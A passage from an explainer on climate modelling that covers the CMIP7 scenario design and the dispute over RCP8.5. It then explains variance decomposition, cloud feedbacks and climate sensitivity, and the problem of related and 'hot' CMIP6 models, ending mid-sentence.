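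In emissions-driven runs, the method of carbon removal also determines which model calculates the amount removed. When a scenario includes new forests, the climate model receives a map of where people plant them and simulates their growth. The trees may store more or less carbon than the integrated assessment model assumed, so a scenario that reaches net zero in that model can miss it somewhat in the climate model. Power stations that burn crops and bury the carbon dioxide are harder to simulate. In a survey of 19 climate modelling teams, about a quarter could simulate the crops and only two could represent how efficiently the power stations capture the gas. ScenarioMIP therefore gives climate models the integrated assessment model's figure for this method.

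### Plausible and probable

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They assign no probabilities to the seven scenarios and warn readers not to treat any of them, even Medium, as the most likely. When CMIP (2025) announced that the World Climate Research Programme had endorsed the set, it similarly described the scenarios as "plausible alternative futures".

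Medium gives researchers a benchmark for measuring the effect of a new policy. It continues what governments are doing now, but it is not a forecast. It includes only the policies that governments had officially implemented by 2025, leaving out pledges and net-zero targets that no policy yet backs, and it keeps those policies in place for 75 years, longer than governments have ever left their policies unchanged. Hausfather thinks governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, though he notes that the United States has weakened its own.

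Several research groups have published probabilistic projections of emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues find these valuable but object that they rest on methodological choices and subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. If ScenarioMIP adopted one set of probabilities, those judgements would carry the authority of the whole project. Emissions also depend on decisions by governments, including some that read the projections.

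The designers still make some judgements about likelihood. They relied on one when they dropped SSP5-8.5, whose likelihood they considered negligible. They also expect people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios in between, because the rule for each pushes at least one assumption to the edge of what is plausible. They leave further judgements to other researchers, and list the scenarios' relative likelihood as a topic worth studying because it would help people assess risks.

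A city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. If High has a one in five chance of coming true, the city should probably build for it, but if the chance is one in five hundred, the money may do more good elsewhere. A scenario with either chance could be called "plausible". When scenarios come without odds, users supply their own, often without noticing. Schmidt complains that banks and consultants have treated CMIP6 projections as real predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed that particular pathways were the most likely. Several competing estimates of the odds, with their assumptions stated, would serve such users better than none, and ScenarioMIP would not have to endorse any of them.

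The probabilities given with the scenarios are easy to misread. Hausfather calculates that if emissions follow Medium, warming has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance by 2150. These percentages reflect scientists' uncertainty about the climate's response and do not include the likelihood that emissions will follow Medium.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs, and its successor SSP5-8.5 became the most disputed scenarios in climate science. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), when researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in ten years and coal use by almost half. RCP8.5 was a baseline, meaning a scenario without any climate policy, and its emissions lay at roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines in the literature. Van Vuuren, a leading designer of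 such scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

Many scientists nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual". It assumed no climate policy, so people mistakenly took it for what would happen without climate policy. But other baselines also assumed no policy, and in some of them emissions were as low as in RCP4.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, blame the confusion partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes a 2021 statement in which Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, still called the "business as usual" description "100% accurate".

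In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published the first detailed criticism of RCP8.5, which concerned coal. The scenario required the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, and even to turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short. They doubted that recoverable reserves would suffice and called such an outcome "exceptionally unlikely". In 2020 Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, made the harsher charge that science had failed to correct itself. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the field should have changed course when the 2017 coal paper appeared.

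In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* (2026), Pielke traces the problem to the separation of storylines from forcing levels. The designers of the RCPs fixed the forcing for 2100 first, and integrated assessment modellers then had to find assumptions that would produce it. Pielke argues that they could reach 8.5 W/m² only by assuming implausible amounts of coal, and that the social and economic assumptions should have come first. He has a point, because modellers can usually find some set of assumptions that produces a chosen forcing, even when that forcing is implausible. The rule for High no longer contains a forcing target, which removes this fault at the top of the range, but the three lowest scenarios still work backwards from a temperature.

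The scenarios' use of coal is also still disputed. In the High scenario, people burn considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies could extract at today's prices with today's technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues reply that the amount is well below estimates of total resources, some of which may become worth extracting. Pielke, in a comment under Schmidt's article, took this as a sign that the designers still assume a return to coal.

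Schmidt argues that climate modellers need the high-end runs whatever the storyline. In its last assessment, the IPCC described the world at 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming by averaging the models when each one reached that temperature. Only the SSP5-8.5 runs supplied enough models for 3 and 4 °C. Strong forcing also makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from chance fluctuations. A high scenario can also compensate for a model that responds too weakly. In one study of the Greenland ice sheet, none of the models produced melting as fast as satellites and other instruments had observed, even under RCP8.5.

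This defence holds for questions about the physics, and it resembles the case for quadrupling carbon dioxide in the DECK. It is weaker when a study also takes dates from the scenario. If a planner reads that a town will face the floods of a 4 °C world in the 2080s, the decade comes from the scenario's emissions and is only as reliable as they are. Pielke and Schmidt agree that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses, but they disagree about how much of the existing research has misused them. Pielke writes of tens of thousands of papers on "a foundation of sand", whereas Schmidt considers it absurd to count mentions of RCP8.5 and treat the total as evidence of misconduct.

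### What the lower top scenario means

In the same simple climate model, SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.7 °C of warming by 2100 and the High scenario to 3.3 °C. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

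On 16 May 2026 Donald Trump claimed on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that it neither produces nor owns scenarios. McSweeney and colleagues note that a scenario is also not a prediction that could turn out wrong. But the designers of scenarios do claim that they are plausible, and critics can dispute that.

The more interesting disagreement is over whether RCP8.5 has "become" implausible. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026), a co-author of the new design, attributes the change to climate action. Chris Smith, another co-author, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible. Pielke and the energy analyst Michael Liebreich reject this. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, Liebreich calls the phrase "no longer plausible"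 a fig leaf for scientists who held on to the scenario for ten years too long.

Hausfather and colleagues think each side is partly right and try to quantify this. Current policies lead to about 1.7 °C less warming in 2100 than RCP8.5. The published baselines lead to about 3.5 °C on average, 0.7 °C more than current policies. Hausfather and colleagues credit progress in policy and technology with that 0.7 °C of the difference. The other 1 °C, by which RCP8.5 exceeds the average baseline, was never likely.

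The estimate depends on the average baseline being a fair guess at where the world was heading. The published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so there is no particular reason to think their average is likely. Hausfather and colleagues admit that the true baseline is unknowable, but they have some independent support. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency and the research project Climate Action Tracker expected 3.5 and 3.6 °C of warming, and Climate Action Tracker now expects 2.6 °C. The coal argument is evidence against RCP8.5, but it cannot show that emissions would have flattened without policy or cheap renewables. The effects of policy and cheap renewables are also hard to separate, because government research and subsidies in several countries helped to make solar power cheap.

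The new top scenario, High, is lower than the old one but could still produce the same temperatures. Its range extends to 4.4 °C in 2100, and the warming continues afterwards, with about a 60 per cent chance of passing 4 °C by 2150. Schmidt notes that the forcing in High reaches 8.5 watts per square metre only about 20 years later than in RCP8.5. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, a statement by the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, PBL, advises planners in the Netherlands to keep the scenario range they already use.

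Pielke expects political pressure on scientists to find larger changes from other causes, such as the carbon cycle, now that projected emissions are lower. His prediction will be hard to test because the switch to emissions-driven runs should widen the range of warming even without such pressure. ScenarioMIP had proposed the switch before anyone had the final emissions.

### How scenarios go out of date

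Scenarios start to go out of date as soon as their observed data end. According to Schmidt, projections took over from observations in 2000 for CMIP3, 2005 for CMIP5, 2014 for CMIP6 and 2023 for CMIP7. In CMIP6, about five years passed between the first integrated assessment runs in 2015 and the last climate runs in 2020. Researchers who study effects on crops or health had to wait for the climate runs, then add local detail and correct errors in them before starting their own work. By the time the IPCC published its assessment of the physical climate in 2021, several of the projected years had already passed, and no scenario had included the COVID-19 pandemic.

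The lowest scenarios go out of date fastest because they require emissions to start falling soon. SSP1-1.9, the lowest in CMIP6, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020. They did not fall, so a scenario with the same aim now has to start from a higher level. Between 2024 and 2100, emissions total 310 billion tonnes in Very Low, compared with about 110 billion in SSP1-1.9. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the teams to make the cuts in Very Low ambitious but realistic up to 2030, so that the scenario would still describe a possible policy when the IPCC and governments used it.

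Old inputs can also remain in use where few people look for them. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, still uses CMIP5's projections of solar output for the years after 2008, and these have not matched the sun's actual output very well.

Schmidt considers ten years between updates far too long and thinks that annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority. But with more frequent updates, one group might run the 2027 scenarios and another the 2028 scenarios, and part of the difference between their results would again come from the inputs, which common scenarios are meant to prevent. Emulators might help, because they could recalculate the results of many climate models for a new scenario with little computing. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this to become more feasible soon, but no emulator can yet supply everything that a full model does. Emulators are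 especially weak on scenarios in which temperatures peak and then fall, because climate modellers have run too few of these to train an emulator on. Several of the seven CMIP7 scenarios follow such a path, so the runs now under way should provide some of the missing data.

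## How identical runs reveal where climate models disagree

When groups use different versions of a scenario, their results can differ even though their models agree. The opposite can also happen, and it is harder to notice. Suppose three climate models give the following warming by 2100, in degrees Celsius:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 4.0 |
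| Model C | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Model C's result is 1 °C higher than model A's under either scenario. But if the group behind model A publishes only its result for scenario 2, and the group behind model C only its result for scenario 1, both report 3.0 °C, because the difference between the scenarios happens to cancel the difference between the models. From these two figures, a reader would conclude that the models agree.

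A single common scenario exposes this disagreement but can hide others. Models A and B match exactly under scenario 1 but differ by a degree under scenario 2. This is one reason CMIP asks for several experiments, including some with very strong forcing.

### How analysts calculate the shares

With the full table, an analyst can work out how much of the spread comes from the models and how much from the scenarios. For models A and C, the four results have a variance of 0.5. Under each scenario, the two models lie half a degree either side of their average, so the variance between models, M, is 0.25. The two models average 2.5 °C under scenario 1 and 3.5 °C under scenario 2, so the variance between scenarios, S, is also 0.25, and models and scenarios each account for half of the total.

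Hawkins and Sutton used the same procedure to fill in their formula, T = M + I + S, for real models. M is the variance between the models' smoothed curves under each scenario, averaged over the three scenarios. S is the variance between the three scenario averages, each taken over all the models. I, the internal variability, is the variance of the wiggles around the smoothed curves, averaged over the models and held constant for the whole century. They also gave less weight to models that simulated too much or too little warming up to 2000, though this made little difference.

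A planner may also want to know the total uncertainty as a fraction of the expected warming. For global temperature, measured from the year 2000, this fraction is smallest about 40 years ahead, when the warming is large compared with chance fluctuations and the scenarios have not yet diverged much. For the British Isles, measured from the 1971 to 2000 average, the minimum comes later, after about 65 years, because chance fluctuations are larger in a small region.

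The shares also vary by place and by variable. In the fourth decade, differences between models make up more than 70 per cent of the variance in temperature at high latitudes, where melting snow and ice strengthen the warming by an amount that differs between models. Lehner and colleagues found that the choice of scenario matters little for rainfall in most places throughout the century. For winter rain and snow near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for over 70 per cent of the uncertainty at the end of the century, so most of it would remain even with a perfect model and a known emissions path.

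### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the three sources as independent. This holds for models A and C, because the gap between them is the same under both scenarios, but not for models A and B, whose four results have a variance of about 0.69. The models account for 18 per cent of that variance if the analyst calculates M under each scenario and then averages, as Hawkins and Sutton did, but only 9 per cent if the analyst averages each model over the scenarios before comparing the models. The difference is an interaction, the part of the variance that belongs to the combination of model and scenario. Real models also interact with scenarios, since they usually differ less under weaker emissions. Lehner and colleagues report that a calculation with interaction terms leads to similar conclusions, so treating the sources as independent makes little difference for these projections.

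The treatment of internal variability is a more serious problem, because models disagree about how large it is. Lehner and colleagues calculated the internal share of the uncertainty in global temperature using the most variable of their seven models and then the least variable. The two results differed by almost 50 percentage points at the start of the century. For summer rain in the Sahel in the first half of the century, the share ranged from about 40 to 80 per cent. Some of these models must have the wrong amount of variability. In some regions the variability also changes as the planet warms. Over the Southern Ocean it falls, perhaps because there is less sea ice, and by mid-century this decline more than halves the contribution of internal variability to the uncertainty.

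M combines differences in the models' basic design with differences in the uncertain numbers that modellers set when they tune the models. To separate the two, several modelling centres would each have to run many versions of their own model with different settings, and CMIP has no such collection of runs.

The shares also depend on how the organisers set up a phase. In the first decade of Lehner and colleagues' analysis (2015 to 2024), scenarios accounted on average for 31 per cent of the variance in local temperature in CMIP5 and 2 per cent in CMIP6. In the fourth decade the figures were 65 and 26 per cent. CMIP5's scenarios separated from the historical record in 2005, so they had ten years to diverge before the period began, whereas CMIP6's separated only in 2014. CMIP6's models also differed more from each other, which further reduced the scenarios' share. Someone who compared only the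 percentages might wrongly conclude that emissions had become less important.

Projections vary more across CMIP6 models than across CMIP5 models, but part of this extra spread disappears when analysts compare the models at the same global temperature instead of in the same year. The spread in global rainfall is then almost identical in CMIP5 and CMIP6. The newer models' rainfall projections for 2080 differ more mainly because their temperature projections for that year differ more. Some of the extra spread in temperature over the British Isles remains.

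### Tracing the difference to clouds

A variance measures how much models disagree, but to fix a model, modellers need to know which process causes the disagreement. The classic example of finding that process comes from the FANGIO project of the 1980s. *Interpretation of cloud-climate feedback as produced by 14 atmospheric general circulation models* (Cess, Potter and colleagues, 1989) compared models from institutions in North America, Europe, China and Japan.

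Normally a modeller adds carbon dioxide and waits for the simulated planet to warm. With a full ocean this takes a very long time, and in the 1980s few groups had the computing power to do it. Cess and colleagues instead prescribed the warming and measured how the flow of energy responded. Each group ran its model with the sea surface 2 °C cooler than normal everywhere, and again with it 2 °C warmer. A warmer planet loses more energy to space. The more steeply this loss rises with temperature, the less the planet has to warm to balance a given forcing, and so the lower the model's sensitivity.

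Sensitivity varied roughly threefold among the 14 models. *On the Use of Cloud Forcing to Estimate Cloud Feedback* (Soden, Broccoli and Hemler, 2004) reports that in a follow-up with 19 models, it ranged from about 0.4 to 1.2 °C for each watt per square metre of forcing. So for every degree of warming, one model lost an extra 2.5 watts per square metre while another lost about 0.8.

To find the cause, Cess and colleagues used the fact that a model can calculate its radiation twice, once with its clouds and once as though the sky were clear, without changing the simulated weather. Imagine two models that both lose an extra 2.0 watts per square metre per degree when the calculation ignores clouds. With clouds included, one loses 2.5 and the other 1.0. Because the two models match when clouds are ignored, the gap of 1.5 must come from clouds. The real models followed this pattern closely enough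 for Cess and colleagues to attribute most of the threefold variation to how the models represented clouds.

The method has a flaw, which Soden and colleagues explained 15 years later. If snow melts beneath a cloud, the clear-sky calculation shows a large increase in absorbed sunlight, because the exposed ground is darker than the snow. The increase is smaller in the calculation that includes the cloud, because the cloud was already reflecting much of that sunlight. The difference between the two calculations therefore suggests that clouds reduced the warming, even though the cloud itself did not change. Clouds also mask changes in water vapour and air temperature.

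Soden and colleagues measured this error in several versions of an atmospheric model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. To isolate the effect of the clouds, they took the temperature, humidity and surface from the run with a cool sea, inserted only the clouds from the run with a warm sea, and repeated the radiation calculation. The simpler method had made the cloud feedback look 0.3 to 0.4 watts per square metre per degree too low. This error is small next to the other feedbacks but large enough to reverse the sign of the cloud feedback. In a 1996 update of the FANGIO comparison, clouds appeared to dampen the warming in 8 of 18 models. After adding 0.3 to correct for the error, clouds amplify the warming in virtually all the models.

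The correction leaves the main finding of 1989 intact, because the error is similar in size across versions and largely cancels when they are compared. The Princeton versions show how strongly clouds can affect the result. When attached to a simple ocean, the most sensitive version warmed by 4.6 °C for doubled carbon dioxide and the least sensitive by 2.3 °C, although both came from the same laboratory during the development of a single model. Most of the difference came from reflected sunlight. As the planet warmed, clouds reflected slightly less of it in the most sensitive version and considerably more in the least sensitive.

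### Climate sensitivity from a straight line

Modellers can now afford a simulated ocean, but they still cannot wait thousands of years for it to settle. They estimate the eventual warming from the abrupt-4xCO2 run with an equation for the planet's energy balance:

R = F + λT

T is the warming compared with the control run. R is the change in the net flow of energy into the planet, F is the forcing, and λ (lambda) is the net feedback, in watts per square metre per degree. In a stable climate λ is negative, so each degree of warming reduces the imbalance. Warming stops when R reaches zero, which gives

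climate sensitivity = −F/λ

if F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

Each year of the run provides one value of T and one of R. Just after the quadrupling, T is near zero and R is large. As the planet warms, T rises and R falls. The analyst plots R against T, with one point for each year, and fits a straight line. The height of the line at zero warming is F, its slope is λ, and the value of T where it would reach R = 0 is the eventual warming. Because the run quadruples carbon dioxide, the analyst halves the forcing and the warming to express them for a doubling.

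Two imaginary models, D and E, have the same forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2, or 7.4 for a quadrupling. Model D has λ = −1.48 and model E has λ = −0.74. Once each has warmed by 2.5 °C in the abrupt-4xCO2 run, the imbalance has fallen from 7.4 to 3.7 in model D and to 5.55 in model E. Model D's line reaches zero at 5 °C and model E's at 10 °C. Halving these values gives sensitivities of 2.5 °C and 5.0 °C.

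Because λ is in the denominator, the same change in a feedback has a much larger effect on model E's sensitivity than on model D's. If clouds amplified the warming by another 0.2 watts per square metre per degree in both models, model D's sensitivity would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 °C, but model E's would rise from 5.0 to 6.9 °C. Models that differ modestly in their cloud feedbacks can therefore differ greatly in how much warming they project, especially if they are already sensitive.

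The straight line is an approximation. In many models λ weakens as the planet warms, partly because the pattern of ocean warming changes, so the points bend away from the line and the eventual warming is higher than the estimate from the line. Researchers therefore call the regression result the effective climate sensitivity. Leaving out the first 20 years of the run raised this estimate by 11 per cent on average in CMIP5 and by 6 per cent in CMIP6. The estimate of F from the line is also uncertain, so it helps that CMIP7 requires modelling groups to measure each model's forcing separately in the piClim runs.

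### The larger spread in CMIP6

In 2019 several groups reported that their new models were more sensitive than any in CMIP5. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2019) applied the regression to the 27 CMIP6 models with data available by that November. Sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C for 28 CMIP5 models. Nine of the new models were above the CMIP5 maximum and one was below the minimum. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C.

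Some centres had submitted several closely related models, so Zelinka and colleagues averaged each centre's models before testing whether the changes could be due to chance. This left 19 values for CMIP6 and 17 for CMIP5. The increase in the spread was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the increase in the average was not (p = 0.16).

They then divided λ into separate feedbacks using radiative kernels, which are tables of how much the energy balance changes in response to a small change in temperature, water vapour or surface reflectivity at each place and height. Multiplying these by the changes in a model's run gives the contribution of each process. For clouds, they started from the difference between clear and cloudy skies and corrected it for the masking that Soden and colleagues had described. The CMIP6 results, in watts per square metre per degree, are:

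| Component of λ | What happens as the planet warms | Average of 27 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | Warmer surface and air give off more heat | −3.28 | 0.05 |
| Lapse rate | Upper air warms more than the surface and gives off extra heat | −0.50 | 0.18 |
| Water vapour | Air holds more vapour, which traps heat | +1.83 | 0.14 |
| Surface reflectivity | Snow and ice shrink, so the surface absorbs more sunlight | +0.45 | 0.09 |
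| Clouds | Clouds change in amount, height and brightness | +0.42 | 0.36 |
| Net feedback (λ) | | −1.00 | 0.34 |

The averages add up to the net value apart from a remainder of 0.08, which reflects the approximations in the kernels. Water vapour is by far the strongest amplifying feedback, but the models largely agree about it. Clouds contribute less than a quarter as much on average, but the models disagree about them far more than about any other component. The moderate spread in the lapse rate and water vapour feedbacks comes partly from counting them separately, because a model whose upper air warms strongly also has more water vapour there, and the two effects offset each other. When Zelinka and colleagues regrouped the terms to account for this, every component except clouds had a standard deviation below 0.1.

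*Supporting Information for "Causes of higher climate sensitivity in CMIP6 models"* (2019) lists the values for each model. Comparing two of the models comes very close to a controlled experiment. The Japanese model MIROC6 and the Canadian model CanESM5 have almost the same forcing, 3.65 and 3.68 watts per square metre, and their feedbacks from everything except clouds are nearly identical. MIROC6 has a cloud feedback of 0.12 and a sensitivity of 2.6 °C, while CanESM5 has a cloud feedback of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 5.6 °C. If CanESM5 had MIROC6's cloud feedback and nothing else changed, its sensitivity would be about 2.8 °C.

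The same list contains cases of false agreement like the one between models A and C. The British model HadGEM3-GC31-LL has a sensitivity of 5.55 °C, close to the 5.64 °C of the Canadian model CanESM5, and its total cloud feedback of 0.79 is also almost the same. But in the British model the feedback comes from sunlight, as clouds reflect less of it in a warmer climate. In the Canadian model the sunlight part is practically zero and the feedback comes from heat that clouds trap. This difference is not visible in the sensitivities, or even in the first round of the decomposition.

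### Why the average rose

Sensitivity depends on both forcing and feedback, and both were slightly higher on average in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. To separate their effects, Zelinka and colleagues shifted the forcing of every CMIP5 model by the difference between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 averages and recalculated the sensitivities. They then made the opposite shift in the CMIP6 models and averaged the two results. The change in forcing explained 0.11 °C of the increase in average sensitivity, or 20 per cent. The same method showed that the change in feedback (λ) explained 0.33 °C, or 61 per cent. The rest came from a change in how forcing and feedback are paired in individual models.

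This last part also explains the extreme values. In every CMIP6 model, the forcing and λ each stayed within the CMIP5 range. In CMIP5, the models with the weakest damping of warming also had the weakest forcing, which kept their sensitivity down, whereas the extreme CMIP6 models combined weak damping with stronger forcing. The Australian CMIP5 model CSIRO-Mk3-6-0, for example, had λ = −0.64 and a forcing of only 2.60, which gave 4.1 °C. The CMIP6 model CanESM5 has almost the same λ but a forcing of 3.68, which gives 5.6 °C.

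On average, only the cloud feedback changed noticeably. To find which clouds were responsible, Zelinka and colleagues compared the effects of clouds on sunlight and on the heat leaving the planet in each grid cell. Low clouds reflect sunlight but have little effect on outgoing heat, so a large change in the sunlight effect with little change in the heat effect points to low clouds. The average feedback from low clouds rose from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre per degree, while the feedback from other clouds fell slightly.

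Most of the increase was outside the tropics, poleward of 30 degrees, and especially over the Southern Ocean. Clouds there contributed 0.4 °C of warming on average in CMIP6, up from 0.1 °C in CMIP5. Low clouds in these regions shrink more as the planet warms in CMIP6 than they did in CMIP5. The remaining clouds also became brighter in CMIP5, which offset some of the warming, but this effect has largely disappeared in CMIP6.

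To find out why, Zelinka and colleagues went back to the control run. Even without any forcing, the sea between 30 and 60 degrees south is warmer in some months than in others, and clouds respond. They measured how cloud cover and cloud water varied with sea temperature and four other weather conditions, such as humidity and the rising or sinking of the air. They then multiplied these relationships by the changes in the same conditions in the abrupt-4xCO2 run. The result correctly predicted the direction of the change between the two generations. In CMIP5, low clouds on average covered more area and held more water when the sea was warmer, but in CMIP6 they hardly responded. The weather conditions changed in similar ways in both generations, so the difference comes from the simplified rules the models use to form clouds.

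A plausible reason is the amount of ice in the models' clouds. Clouds over the Southern Ocean often contain liquid droplets even when they are below freezing. In a model whose clouds hold a lot of ice today, warming weakens the processes by which ice removes water from them, so the clouds last longer and hold more water. CMIP6 models tend to start with more liquid and less ice, which limits this effect. Zelinka and colleagues treat the explanation as provisional, and it may not apply to every model. It seems not to apply to CanESM5, whose cloud feedback comes almost entirely from trapped heat. Zelinka and colleagues also analyzed only 27 of the 102 models they expected to run these experiments.

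### Locating a disagreement and settling it

Comparing MIROC6 with CanESM5 shows that clouds are responsible for their different sensitivities, but it doesn't show which model represents clouds better. To judge that, scientists need evidence from outside the comparison, such as satellite observations, theory, or simulations detailed enough to represent individual clouds. This takes much longer than finding the source of the disagreement. Cess and colleagues had identified clouds as the main source by 1989, and 30 years later clouds were still the main source and the range of sensitivities had grown.

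Modellers have made some progress on particular types of cloud. Low clouds in the tropics have long been a major source of disagreement, but their shrinking cover adds to the warming in all but one of the CMIP6 models. The spread between models has also narrowed, although the change is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). Zelinka and colleagues suggest that better observations and high-resolution simulations have given modellers a clearer target.

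Improving one process in a model, such as its clouds over the Southern Ocean, may not make its climate sensitivity more accurate. In earlier experiments with a single American model, correcting the clouds' mixture of ice and liquid to match observations changed the cloud feedback in much the same way as the average changed between CMIP5 and CMIP6. This is a reason to take the stronger feedback seriously. But an error in the old clouds may have been cancelling an error elsewhere in the model. Correcting only the clouds would then leave the other error with its full effect, which could make the model's sensitivity less accurate. Zelinka and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether the high sensitivities are realistic.

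Past warming is a weak test of which models have the right sensitivity. Some highly sensitive models reproduce the observed temperature record and others do not, and a model can match it for the wrong reason if its aerosols cool the planet too much. The test is weaker still because the new feedback acts over the Southern Ocean, which carries heat into the deep sea efficiently. Extra sunlight absorbed there warms the surface only slowly and may have left little trace in the record so far.

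The relationships from the control run offer a more direct test, because satellites observe how real clouds respond to warm and cool months. Without waiting for the planet to warm by several degrees, scientists can check whether low clouds over the Southern Ocean become more extensive when the sea is warmer, as they did in CMIP5 models, or hardly change, as in CMIP6 models.

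## What the spread of climate models does not show

The models in CMIP6 have climate sensitivities ranging from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. They were not randomly sampled, as people are for a national poll, so their spread is not necessarily the range of what could really happen, and their average is not necessarily the best estimate.

### An ensemble of opportunity

CMIP takes results from any group willing and able to run the experiments. Researchers call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) points out that its make-up depends on which centres are interested and have the money and computers to take part. The next phase of CMIP may therefore produce a different average even if scientists have learned nothing new about the climate.

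Each modelling group builds the best model it can and tunes it to match observations, rather than trying to cover the range of possibilities. Once the match is good, modellers rarely look for other settings that fit the past equally well but give a different projection. In 2007 the global climate models had climate sensitivities of about 2.0 to 4.5 °C, but several studies with simpler models, or with many versions of one model, had found a substantial chance of a value above 4.5 °C. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the true uncertainty is probably at least as large as the spread between models. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues add that nobody knows how much larger it is.

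The models are also related. Many ocean models use the same formula for the mixing caused by eddies, and some groups borrow whole components from others. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) compared models by their simulated temperature and rainfall alone. Models from the same institution, models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model grouped together. In a sequel, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that CMIP5 models matched observations better than older ones and that the poorest models had disappeared, but that most CMIP5 models were still closely tied to their predecessors.

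Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, mainly through their atmosphere code. They sorted the models into 14 families, which Kuma reduced to 12 in a 2023 presentation of the work. About 70 per cent of the model versions in CMIP6 came from the three largest families, compared with about half in CMIP3 and CMIP5. One of these families descends from an American model whose code is public, and another from European weather forecasting code that many centres are licensed to use. A model can have many descendants simply because its code is easy to get.

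### How near-copies shift an average

Suppose that three unrelated models, F, G and H, have sensitivities of 2, 3 and 4 °C. Two more centres then join, each with an existing model that it has renamed and barely changed.

| | F, G and H only | Two copies of H added | Two copies of G added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities (°C) | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
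| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Copying model H raises the average by 0.4 °C without adding any evidence. The effect of copying model G is harder to notice, because the average does not change but the models appear to agree more closely.

Kuma and colleagues tested how much shared ancestry matters in CMIP by giving each branch of the models' family tree equal total weight, however many models it contained. In their data, average sensitivity rose by 0.47 °C between CMIP5 and CMIP6 when every model counted equally, but by only 0.06 °C with the ancestry weights. Much of the increase may therefore come from which models the centres chose to copy. However, the weights widened the gap in average forcing between the two generations. Kuma and colleagues also acknowledge that centres may copy a model because it is good, in which case weighting by ancestry discards their judgement.

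### Errors that all models share

Averaging several models is still useful because some of their errors cancel, so the average usually matches today's climate better than any single model does. But the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that the average can be expected to do better only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

If each of n models has its own random error of typical size s, and all of them share an error b, then

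typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

With s = 1 °C and b = 0.5 °C, one model is typically wrong by 1.12 °C and the average of 25 models by 0.54 °C. With 100 models the error falls to 0.51 °C, and it never falls below 0.5 °C, however many are added. The spread between the models contains no information about b, because an error they all share does not make them differ.

Since 1979 the sea surface has cooled slightly in the eastern equatorial Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and warmed in the western Pacific. Models generally simulate extra warming in the eastern Pacific and a warming Southern Ocean. *Systematic climate model biases* (Wills, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compared large ensembles from 16 models with the observed trends from 1979 to 2020 to test whether chance could explain the mismatch. If the models represent internal variability correctly, differences this large had less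 than a 5 per cent probability of occurring by chance.

That leaves two explanations, which may both be true. The models may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases and other forcings, or their slow natural fluctuations may be too weak. Wills and colleagues find a hint of the first in the western Pacific and eastern Indian Ocean. The observed warming there also differs from the warming in the models, and natural fluctuations over several decades are thought to be small. The hint is not decisive, because the belief that these fluctuations are small is partly based on the same models.

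CMIP6 models with a simulated ocean also do not reproduce the expansion of Antarctic sea ice between 1985 and 2014, according to Mutton and Andrews (2025), in *Biases in Climate Model Global Warming Trends*. The additional ice reflected more sunlight, but in the models the ice shrank, so their Southern Ocean absorbed more sunlight.

### The hot models

For decades the IPCC used the average and spread of the models as its estimate of future warming. This practice, often called "model democracy", worked reasonably well because the models' range of sensitivity happened to agree with other evidence. In CMIP6 it no longer did. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) called this the "hot model" problem in *Climate simulations*, a comment in *Nature*. Their longer article for Carbon Brief, *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), reports that 18 per cent of CMIP6 models had a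 sensitivity above 5 °C. Tebaldi and Knutti had warned that the spread of an ensemble was too narrow, but in CMIP6 it was too wide at the top.

In its sixth assessment the IPCC estimated sensitivity without averaging the models. It drew on three main kinds of evidence:

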